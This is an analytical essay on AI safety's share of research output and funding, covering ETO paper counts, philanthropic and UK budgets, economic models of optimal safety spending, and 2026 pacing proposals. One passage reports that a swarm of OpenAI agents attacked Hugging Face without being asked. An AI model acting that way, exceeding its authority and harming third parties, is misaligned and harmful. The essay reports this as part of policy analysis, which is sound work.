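Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, citing two sources. The first is *Exploring clusters of research in three areas of AI safety*, a 2022 paper by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Acharya also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Bengio. The second is the Research Almanac, an online database from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown project that counts research papers by topic.

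ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and put them at 2% of all AI research. That is the midpoint of the 1–3% range given by Bengio and colleagues, who don't explain how they chose its width.

No journal or subject heading covers the whole of AI safety, so ETO wrote its own definition. It counts research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. Staff at the Georgetown centre labelled a sample of articles by this definition. ETO then wrote simple automatic rules based on keywords and clues such as publication year, and kept those that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged. It used these rules to roughly label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, tested it, and ran it on every English-language AI article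 in its database.

The definition is deliberately broad. It covers explainability, bias, and robustness to noisy or unfamiliar data, so a paper on keeping a medical scanner accurate after a hospital changes its equipment would probably count alongside one on models that deceive their overseers. But it usually excludes public policy, research agendas, most work on privacy, and studies of safety research itself, so Toner and Acharya's paper and the 2024 paper that cites it would probably not count.

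Someone who worries mainly about loss of human control would count far fewer papers as safety research. The prominent research clusters in ETO's first analysis included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data.

### The newest count

The next edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and again put the share at about 2%. The current data run from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

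ETO's *AI safety* page gives each leading country's number of safety articles and its percentage of the world total, and a matching ETO page does the same for AI research as a whole. Dividing a country's article count by its percentage gives the world total. For example, the 11,829 American safety articles are 21% of the total, so there are about 56,000 worldwide. The shares in this table come from the same two pages.

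| 2019–2024 | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety share | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |
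| World | about 56,000 | about 1.85 million | 3.0% | – | – |

The American share is close to the 5% that Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported for 2017–2021. China and India lower the world figure because they publish about 35% of AI articles but little on safety in English. ETO doesn't count articles that appeared only in Chinese, so the true Chinese share could be higher or lower.

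In all five countries, safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole. China's safety share roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, and the US share rose by about a quarter. Because the share was rising, the six-year total understates its recent level, and safety probably made up more than 3% of the papers published in 2024.

The rise from 2% to 3% between editions is less impressive than it looks, because ETO rounded its earlier figure, which could have been as high as 2.5%, and has since improved its database. Classifier errors also matter because safety articles are so rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the articles on other subjects, about 18,000 of the 56,000 articles counted as safety research would be mistakes. Any safety articles it missed would make the count too low.

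The ten companies that publish most on safety contributed to fewer than 1,800 of the 56,000 safety articles, although safety's share of their own papers tends to be above average (7% at Microsoft and Meta, 9% at IBM). Over the same six years, researchers published nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, more than three times as many as on safety.

Weighting articles by citations raises safety's share somewhat. In the 2018–2023 edition, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so safety's 2% of articles received about 3.5% of citations.

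### What philanthropists give

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that passes donations to AI safety projects, lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026, as of 1 November. Many entries are Manifund's best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | $250 million |
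| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is funded mainly by the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made as a cofounder of Facebook. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

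The $1.85 billion figure is too high for safety research done in 2026. It includes some money twice, for instance when Coefficient gives to a smaller funder that makes its own grants. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area by November, and it also counts defences against biological threats and AI's effects on young people. Leaving the foundation out lowers the total to $1.6 billion. Much of the rest pays for training courses, policy work and events.

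Timing matters more, because many grants last for years. Coefficient's recent ones include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If the average grant pays for two years of work, half in the year of the award and half in the next, spending in 2026 comes to about $1.2 billion (half of $1.85 billion plus half of $566 million).

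Most of this money goes to independent safety organisations, so adding their budgets to the funders' totals would count much of it twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers, and all three are in Manifund's list. The largest grant was $160 million from Coefficient for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous alignment research.

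Safety funding could keep growing quickly, but few people are available to distribute it. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. At the 2026 funding level, each would be responsible for roughly $30 million to $60 million a year. Coefficient calls staff time its main constraint.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That money would go to all causes, but if a twentieth of it went to AI safety, it would more than double the 2026 total. TNW points out that this would also tie funding for outside scrutiny of AI companies to those companies' share prices.

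### What governments give, and Britain's share

The calls for a third of AI research funding to go to safety addressed public funders as well as companies. Britain is a good test case for public funders because it publishes separate budgets for safety and AI research over the same four years.

The safety figure is the budget of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and develops ways to reduce their risks. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and plans £60 million a year for the following four years, a total of £240 million over those four years. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* reports £1.6 billion in AI research funding for 2026 to 2030 from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder.

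The institute's £240 million can also be compared with the government's whole AI Opportunities Action Plan, which includes it. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* puts the plan at £2 billion. Much of the plan isn't research, though, and up to £500 million is for a unit meant to build up Britain's own AI industry.

| Base | Calculation (£ million) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI's direct AI funding plus the institute | 240 ÷ (1,600 + 240) | 13% |
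| AI Opportunities Action Plan | 240 ÷ 2,000 | 12% |
| UKRI's direct AI funding plus the Action Plan | 240 ÷ (1,600 + 2,000) | 6.7% |
| UKRI plus the institute, if a tenth of UKRI's AI money goes to safety | (240 + 160) ÷ 1,840 | 22% |

The 13% in the top row is the best available figure for safety's share of the government's AI research budget, but it could be too high or too low. UKRI also spends money on AI within its broader programmes, and counting that money would lower the share. But UKRI lists explainable AI and systems that keep a human in the loop among its priorities, so part of the £1.6 billion pays for safety in ETO's broad sense. The bottom row assumes that a tenth of it does.

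On the same base, Britain would need another £373 million of safety research over the four years to bring safety's share to a third, equal to about 23% of UKRI's direct AI funding. The institute's budget instead falls by 9% in cash terms after 2025–26, while UKRI makes AI its largest investment area.

Britain probably devotes a larger share of its AI research funding to safety than most governments do, so its share isn't a good estimate of theirs. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per award for a year's work on interpretability, control and similar problems. The programme's total cost is unclear, and the size of an award isn't enough to calculate safety's share.

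The British institute's Alignment Project combines public and private money. Manifund describes it as a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing time worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, compared with roughly $80 million a year for the institute at an exchange rate of about $1.30 to the pound.

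### One dollar in how many?

The philanthropic total, the institute and Nvidia's gift add up to about $2 billion of safety funding from outside the frontier labs in 2026. This leaves out other governments' spending, but the estimate is already high because it counts some money twice and includes multi-year grants.

An estimate of worldwide AI research spending has to start with the companies. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, and if half of it goes to research, as in 2025, that is $25 billion. Anthropic's research compute comes to about $19 billion if two thirds of its compute spending goes to research and the fourth quarter matches the third. The two add up to $44 billion. If Google, Meta, xAI, the Chinese labs, universities and governments together spend about as much as these two companies, the world total is around $90 billion. If they spend twice as much, it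 is around $130 billion. Both totals are guesses, and they leave out OpenAI's and Anthropic's research salaries.

Investment in data centres is a much larger base for the comparison. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the investments that AI developers have announced at hundreds of billions of dollars. The bottom row below uses a round $500 billion.

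| Base | Amount | Spending for each $1 of outside safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic | $44 billion | $22 |
| All AI research, lower guess | $90 billion | $45 |
| All AI research, higher guess | $130 billion | $65 |
| Data-centre investment | $500 billion | $250 |

Data-centre investment is a poor denominator for safety's share of AI research. The buildings and chips last for years, and many of them serve customers. The rent a lab pays for research chips also already covers part of the cost of the data centre, so adding construction to research spending would count that part twice.

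People often quote ratios of 1 to 100 or 1 to 1,000 for safety against capabilities. Hinton's 99 to 1, a figure of speech from 2023, is close to the first of these, as is the bottom of the 1–3% range for publications. ETO's latest count puts the ratio of safety papers to other AI papers at about 1 to 32 worldwide, 1 to 21 in the United States and 1 to 67 in China. A ratio of 1 to 100 now looks too pessimistic for both papers and spending, even before counting what the labs spend on safety. It may still be about right if safety is defined narrowly. If only a third of ETO's safety papers dealt with the risks of advanced systems, those papers would be 1% of AI research.

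The origin of the 1 to 1,000 ratio is less clear. It doesn't fit any reasonable estimate of AI research spending in 2026, because $2 billion for safety would imply $2 trillion for AI research. A few years ago, it was easier to get this ratio by comparing a few grants with the whole industry's investment. For example, Coefficient's $168 million in 2024 is a thousandth of $168 billion, but a total that large would have to include a lot of construction.

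Philanthropic giving has more than tripled, but OpenAI and Anthropic's spending on research compute has grown slightly faster. In 2025 the two companies spent roughly $12.6 billion on it, or $22 for every philanthropic dollar in Manifund's list. In 2026 the ratio is about $24 to $1.

### A range for the worldwide share

Safety's share of worldwide AI research spending also has to include the safety research that labs fund themselves. Anthropic's safety share, 6% of its research compute, would be about $1.2 billion in 2026. The three cases below differ mainly in their assumptions about everyone else.

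| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI research | $130 billion | $110 billion | $90 billion |
| Safety funding from outside the labs | $1.3 billion | $1.6 billion | $2 billion |
| Anthropic's safety compute | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Safety's share of all other AI research spending | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| Safety's share of all AI research | 1.9% | 5% | 8.2% |

A fair estimate of safety's share of AI research spending in 2026 is therefore 2–8%. The low case is a minimum, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind plainly do some safety research. The high case requires every other lab and university to match Anthropic's share, which is unlikely.

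The range is wide mostly because the other labs don't disclose their shares. In the middle case, raising their figure from 0% to 6% raises the worldwide share from 2.5% to 7.5%. Raising outside funding from $1.3 billion to $2 billion changes the worldwide share by only about 0.6 percentage points, and lowering the total from $130 billion to $90 billion changes it by about as much. A reliable figure from OpenAI or Google would narrow the range more than a perfect list of the world's grants.

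All three cases use a strict definition like Anthropic's, and a looser one could take the worldwide share past 8%.

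## What share do economic models recommend?

A few economists have tried to calculate how much to spend on AI safety instead of picking a round number. Their answers range from nothing to more than a quarter of national income, and most are not expressed as shares of AI research.

They start from a simple rule. Society should keep spending on safety as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar's worth of expected harm, and stop when it prevents exactly a dollar's worth. If δ(x) is the probability of catastrophe when society spends x on safety, and L is the dollar value of what a catastrophe would destroy, the best x satisfies

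−δ′(x) × L = 1,

where −δ′(x) is the amount by which one more dollar lowers the probability.

US government agencies usually value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $1 billion research project is worth its cost if it lowers the chance that all of them die by more than 1 in 3.4 million. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, applies the same condition to one person, who should keep spending until an extra dollar cuts their own risk of death by only one in ten million.

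The rule sets the budget by the value of the last dollar spent, so safety research could be extremely valuable overall and still need only a small budget. This would happen if a few cheap projects removed most of the danger. The rule also gives an amount of money, which must be divided by a total to get a share.

### Jones's answer, as a share of GDP

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, divided by GDP. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats society as one typical person who faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a dangerous period, ten years long in the main case. Until then this person splits each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk. Anyone who survives gets to enjoy the rest of life. Rearranged, the rule becomes

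s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, counted in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so even weak measures against a small risk would justify spending nearly 2% of GDP.

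This sum treats η as fixed, although it changes with the amount spent. For the full solution, Jones assumes that the chance of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones also gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

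| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

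Recommended spending falls if safety work is less effective than in the main case, because the money then buys too little safety to justify spending as much. It also falls if safety work is more effective, because less money is then needed.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP, but the results varied widely. Recommended spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them. It is zero when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it, for instance if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective as in the main case.

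In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones declined to name an exact figure but said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general, without relying on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

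Judith Chevalier, who discussed Jones's paper for the volume that includes it, doubted that governments value lives this way when everyone's life is at stake. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) tested this using spending on asteroid defense. By her rough figures, the United States spent about $3 billion on deflecting asteroids and so lowered the ten-year chance of losing its population by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses once ten years have passed. If life were valued at a tenth as much, Jones's main case would recommend spending nothing.

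Past government spending doesn't necessarily show how much governments should spend. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority, and she suggests that people may be bad at judging small probabilities. Her point about who benefits is harder to answer. Jones took encouragement from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, whereas a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone else for free, which gives other countries a reason to let it pay.

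### Why this isn't a research budget

One per cent of American GDP is about $310 billion a year, and the main case's 15.8% is about $4.9 trillion. Worldwide spending on AI research in 2026 is roughly $90–130 billion, as estimated in the previous section. If all non-safety spending in the middle estimate stayed the same, an extra $310 billion for safety would make up about three quarters of the new total. Raising safety's share to a third would take about $52 billion a year, or 0.17% of American GDP.

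Quoting Jones's "at least 1%" as a recommended safety share of AI research therefore greatly understates the recommendation. Citing the 15.8% as rough support for a fifth confuses two totals that differ by a factor of several hundred. Jones's spending also doesn't all have to be research. The model doesn't specify what the money buys, and defences against engineered viruses would fit it as well as work on AI systems would.

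Jones also assumes that AI development goes ahead regardless, so safety spending doesn't reduce it. Lashkari questions whether the two can be separated, since most of the safety measures that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 would also affect development. A lab can't separate them, because a chip running a safety experiment can't train a stronger model or serve customers at the same time.

### Gan's model of one lab

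Li Gan's November 2026 model, mentioned earlier in the discussion of one third, addresses that choice between uses of chips. Gan models a single lab through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the lab puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety's share of research compute is therefore 9.1%, the same as at the invented lab in the first section.

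The lab's compute doubles every six months, and by the end its own models make research ten times as fast. The risk is a permanent loss of human control. Part of this risk builds up each month that a powerful model exists, and part comes from each step to a stronger model, no matter how slowly the lab takes that step. Both parts grow as models become more capable, and three quarters of the total risk falls in roughly the last three months.

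In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all future danger. At the 5% share, a year of research cuts later danger by almost two thirds. Gan assumes that half of the learning at that share would happen without any dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Because of these diminishing returns, quadrupling the share to 20% speeds up learning by only half.

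### How much would a target slow capabilities research?

The pace of capabilities research in the model also depends on a square root:

new pace ÷ old pace = √(new capabilities compute ÷ old capabilities compute).

Suppose Gan's lab keeps the compute that serves its customers unchanged and raises safety's share of the 55 units it uses for research. A one-third target cuts capabilities research from 50 units to 36.7, as at the invented lab. The square root of 36.7 ÷ 50 is 0.86, so the lab works at 86% of its old pace. A one-fifth target leaves 44 units for capabilities research, and the lab works at 94% of its old pace.

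The table also shows the delay in finishing the takeoff period and the probability of catastrophe. Both come from putting these constant shares into Gan's equations, starting from the model's assumed 75% risk at full speed.

| Safety's share of research compute | Safety (units) | Capabilities (units) | Pace | Delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (full speed) | 5 | 50 | 100% | – | 75% |
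| One fifth | 11 | 44 | 94% | 0.7 months | 61% |
| One third | 18.3 | 36.7 | 86% | 1.8 months | 47% |
| One half | 27.5 | 27.5 | 74% | 3.5 months | 33% |

Slowing to 86% of the old pace adds less than three months to the original 18, because the lab's compute keeps growing and it has more chips by the time it reaches each stage. With fixed compute, the same work would take about 21 months.

Gan assumes that pace scales with the square root of compute, but also tests other relationships. If pace were directly proportional to compute, a one-third target would cut it to 73% and delay the end by 2.4 months. If pace responded much more weakly (as compute to the power 0.3), the delay would be about 1.3 months. A lab that starts with less safety research would slow down slightly more. Under the square-root assumption, a lab starting at Anthropic's 6% would fall to 84% of its old pace.

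These delays are much shorter than Gan's 12-month limit, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up. They weaken the complaint that a one-third target would cripple a lab, at least one with a comfortable lead. A lab that is two months ahead could lose nearly all of its lead if it met the target and its rivals did not. The model also leaves out researchers. If a lab could staff its new safety projects only by moving its best people from capabilities teams, the slowdown would be larger than the chip-based estimate.

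### Who should give up the compute?

The lab could instead take the extra safety compute from customers. Capabilities research would then stay at 50 units, and new models would arrive on time. Safety would need 25 units to make up a third of research compute, which would leave customers with 25 instead of 45.

In the main case of Gan's model, a regulator minimizes the probability of catastrophe without letting customers lose more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the lab keeps its compute shares constant and customers bear the whole loss, the lab can devote up to 14.8% of all compute, or 23% of research compute, to safety. At that share, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

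Better timing lowers the risk to 51% at the same cost. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety, then reduces the share in steps until it is back to 5% at around month 15. Starting high helps because knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, and because customers lose less while the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a schedule of this kind lowers it to 14%.

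The case for an early start depends partly on the main version's assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. That assumption looks doubtful. It implies that a 5% share produces as much knowledge in the first month as in the eighteenth, when the lab has eight times the compute. If more chips brought more learning, the lab would have a better reason to keep some of its safety work for later.

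Moving compute from capabilities research to safety delays stronger models, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. In the main case, a unit of compute moved from capabilities to safety removes 25% more danger than a unit moved from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will release when it is finished. If customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period, they could use most of those chips, so the delay would be a large loss and the compute for safety should come from their share now. Below that threshold, capabilities research should give up compute as well. In the version where customers never use more than 45%, the best constant split is 40.7% for capabilities, 14.3% for safety and 45% for customers, which puts safety at 26% of research compute.

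The answer also changes if the lab already devotes more than 64% of its compute to research. Anthropic's stock market filing shows that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was not for serving paying customers. Gan concludes that a company in this position should take extra safety compute from capabilities research. This conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because the 73% includes free users and internal use of the company's models, so the research share could be below 64%.

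### Scenarios, not estimates

Gan's probabilities show only what follows from assumed numbers, so they aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose proposals the next section covers. Gan chose the shares of compute, the growth rate and the tenfold speed-up.

Gan treats 75% as the top of a range of starting risks. The best customer-funded schedule lowers the risk to 5.3% if it starts at 10%, and to 2.6% if it starts at 5%. Safety research removes the same proportion of the accumulated danger in each case, because Gan scales the danger without changing how well the research works. The fall from 75% to 51% is not evidence that AI is dangerous, or independent evidence that safety research works, because Gan assumes both.

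The comparisons within the model are more reliable than its risk levels. For example, changing the starting risk doesn't affect who should pay. But that answer depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, which Gan describes as chosen rather than measured.

### Why competing labs choose too little

Gan's regulator controls a single lab, but real labs have rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but slows the firm down.

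The first firm to finish takes the prize, but everyone suffers if any firm causes a disaster. Bengio and colleagues compared this externality to dumping waste in rivers. As the number of firms grows, each one puts a larger share of its resources into speed. If the industry's total resources stay the same, adding firms therefore shifts some resources from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely.

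If there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her school's news service, that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This may be why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds every firm would remove the pressure on each to cut safety.

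The number of firms also changes the effects of other policies. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are few firms it can also make disaster less likely, because they use some of the extra resources for safety. Capping every firm's compute could then make disaster more likely, so a regulator who wants more safety research might do better to require firms to use a share of their compute for it.

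*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing labs under a rule that makes each put 25% of its compute into safety. In the model, the labs respond by raising capabilities research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which leaves none for serving customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would have fallen to 46% if capabilities research had stayed at 50%, so the extra capabilities research cancels about a quarter of the rule's benefit.

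The labs in this model abandon their customers because they care only about the prize at the end and earn nothing along the way. No real lab would go that far, but a milder version of the response is plausible, and a rule that set only a safety share would do nothing to prevent it. In this model, slowing down lowers the risk far more than raising the safety share does. When all three labs agree on the pace that is best for them jointly, the probability of catastrophe falls to 6%, with safety still at 5% of compute.

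Economists disagree about what one careful lab can achieve on its own. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and safely, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up depending on how large the prize is compared with what every survivor keeps, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) when two profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government help. Their model assumes that safety research advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so it can't be used to work out the right safety share.

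Competition can increase spending on some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines firms that build products on another company's model, and harms such as toxic output and misinformation. It finds that competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The company supplying the model can still spend too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefit its safety work brings to others. The AGI race probably differs because customers can notice an offensive chatbot and switch to another, but can't choose a supplier that will spare them from a worldwide catastrophe.

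The competition models explain why a lab is likely to choose too low a safety share, but they don't show how much too low, since that depends on how much good more safety research would do.

### The number nobody has measured

The rule at the start of this section requires a value for −δ′(x), the reduction in risk from one more dollar of safety spending. Nobody has measured this reduction, either per dollar or per unit of compute.

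Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and tries values from 0 to 99% in the simulations. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 40% if outside assessors had to estimate each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause during which safety research continues at 5% of compute, and works out how productive the research must be to produce it. Gan therefore derives the productivity of research from a guess about a system of regulation that nobody has tried, as does the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

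The result depends heavily on this guess. Under the guess that the pause would bring the risk to 40%, Gan's best schedule ends with a 51% probability of catastrophe. A guess of 30% implies that safety research is more productive, and the probability falls to 43%. With a guess of 50%, it rises to 58%.

Better data would help, but it can't come from counting accidents when the catastrophe has never happened. Gan suggests measuring how much particular safety work reduces the risk that assessors assign to a system, rather than counting the papers or tests it produces. This would be an improvement, but it would measure assessors' opinions, which might all be wrong in the same direction.

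Given this gap, none of the models supports one third in particular. In Jones's main case, the best level of safety spending is far more than a third of spending on AI research, and in a third of the simulations it is zero. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors show whether competition raises or lowers the share, but not what the share should be. Gan's model comes closest to one third. If the lab can change its shares only once, and customers pay, the best schedule gives safety 34% of research compute for the first twelve months and 9% after that.

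Even this result depends on the 11.5% limit on lost service, which Gan chose as a matter of policy. Keeping safety at a third of research compute for the whole period by cutting service to customers would reduce that service by 25.5%. A regulator willing to accept that loss could require a constant third, and one willing to accept a larger loss could require more. If lives are worth what Jones assumes, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 24 percentage points is worth $2.4 million to each American, and a limit of two months of a lab's service looks far too strict. If safety research does much less than Gan assumes, giving up even that much service might be a waste.

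## What do the compute-share proposals of 2026 ask for?

The calls of 2023 asked for at least a third of research budgets to go to safety, with no limit on the rest. The most detailed proposals of 2026 would also cap capabilities research. They are meant to slow AI development, and they treat safety research as one use for the time and chips that a slowdown would free.

### Pacing without a number

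In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive also called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

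He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. But now, he argued, an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that each lab give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

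*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all backed the essay within nine hours. Hassabis said the details needed work, and Berkowitz wondered whether the four men agreed on what "slow" meant.

None of them appears to have named a share for safety research. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. Five days later, the company published an estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Both statements can be true because "efforts" covers more than compute, but the essay gives no figure that anyone could hold the company to.

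The sequel came in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlined five principles for US legislation:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- pacing the frontier

These principles govern how carefully and how fast a company may proceed, and they don't seem to include a minimum for safety research. Anthropic's main voluntary step, its work with embedded evaluators, doesn't include one either. Amodei did want federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A state could therefore add its own minimum share.

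Between the two essays, on 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. The companies promised four layers of control: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Published accounts of the terms mention no percentage for safety, and a company could put all four layers in place whether it spent 1% or 50% of its research compute on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Steinbock (2026) objected in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that it had no effective means of enforcement.

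### Two floors that leave 5% for capabilities

The numbers came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo has led since leaving OpenAI. According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), Kokotajlo thinks the top companies should use none of their computing power to improve models. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) offers the US government several less drastic options alongside a temporary pause.

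One option would require a company to use at least 70% of its total compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. Safety research would get at least five times as much compute as capabilities research, or at least 83% of research compute. At the invented lab in the first section, capabilities research would shrink from 50 units to at most 5.

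The plan requires publication because the group doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research. Most projects mix the two, and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. Under the plan, an auditor would check mainly that the company had published its code and results. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to cheat.

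If a lab must publish everything, its safety researchers will avoid its newest models and methods for fear of leaking them, and their results may have little relevance to the systems that matter most. So the group would allow exceptions, for example for code that reveals how a model is built. It would also start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used it all for capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the rules were working. Companies could meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

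Even then, the group assumes in its projections that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, doubling the effective compute behind capabilities research.

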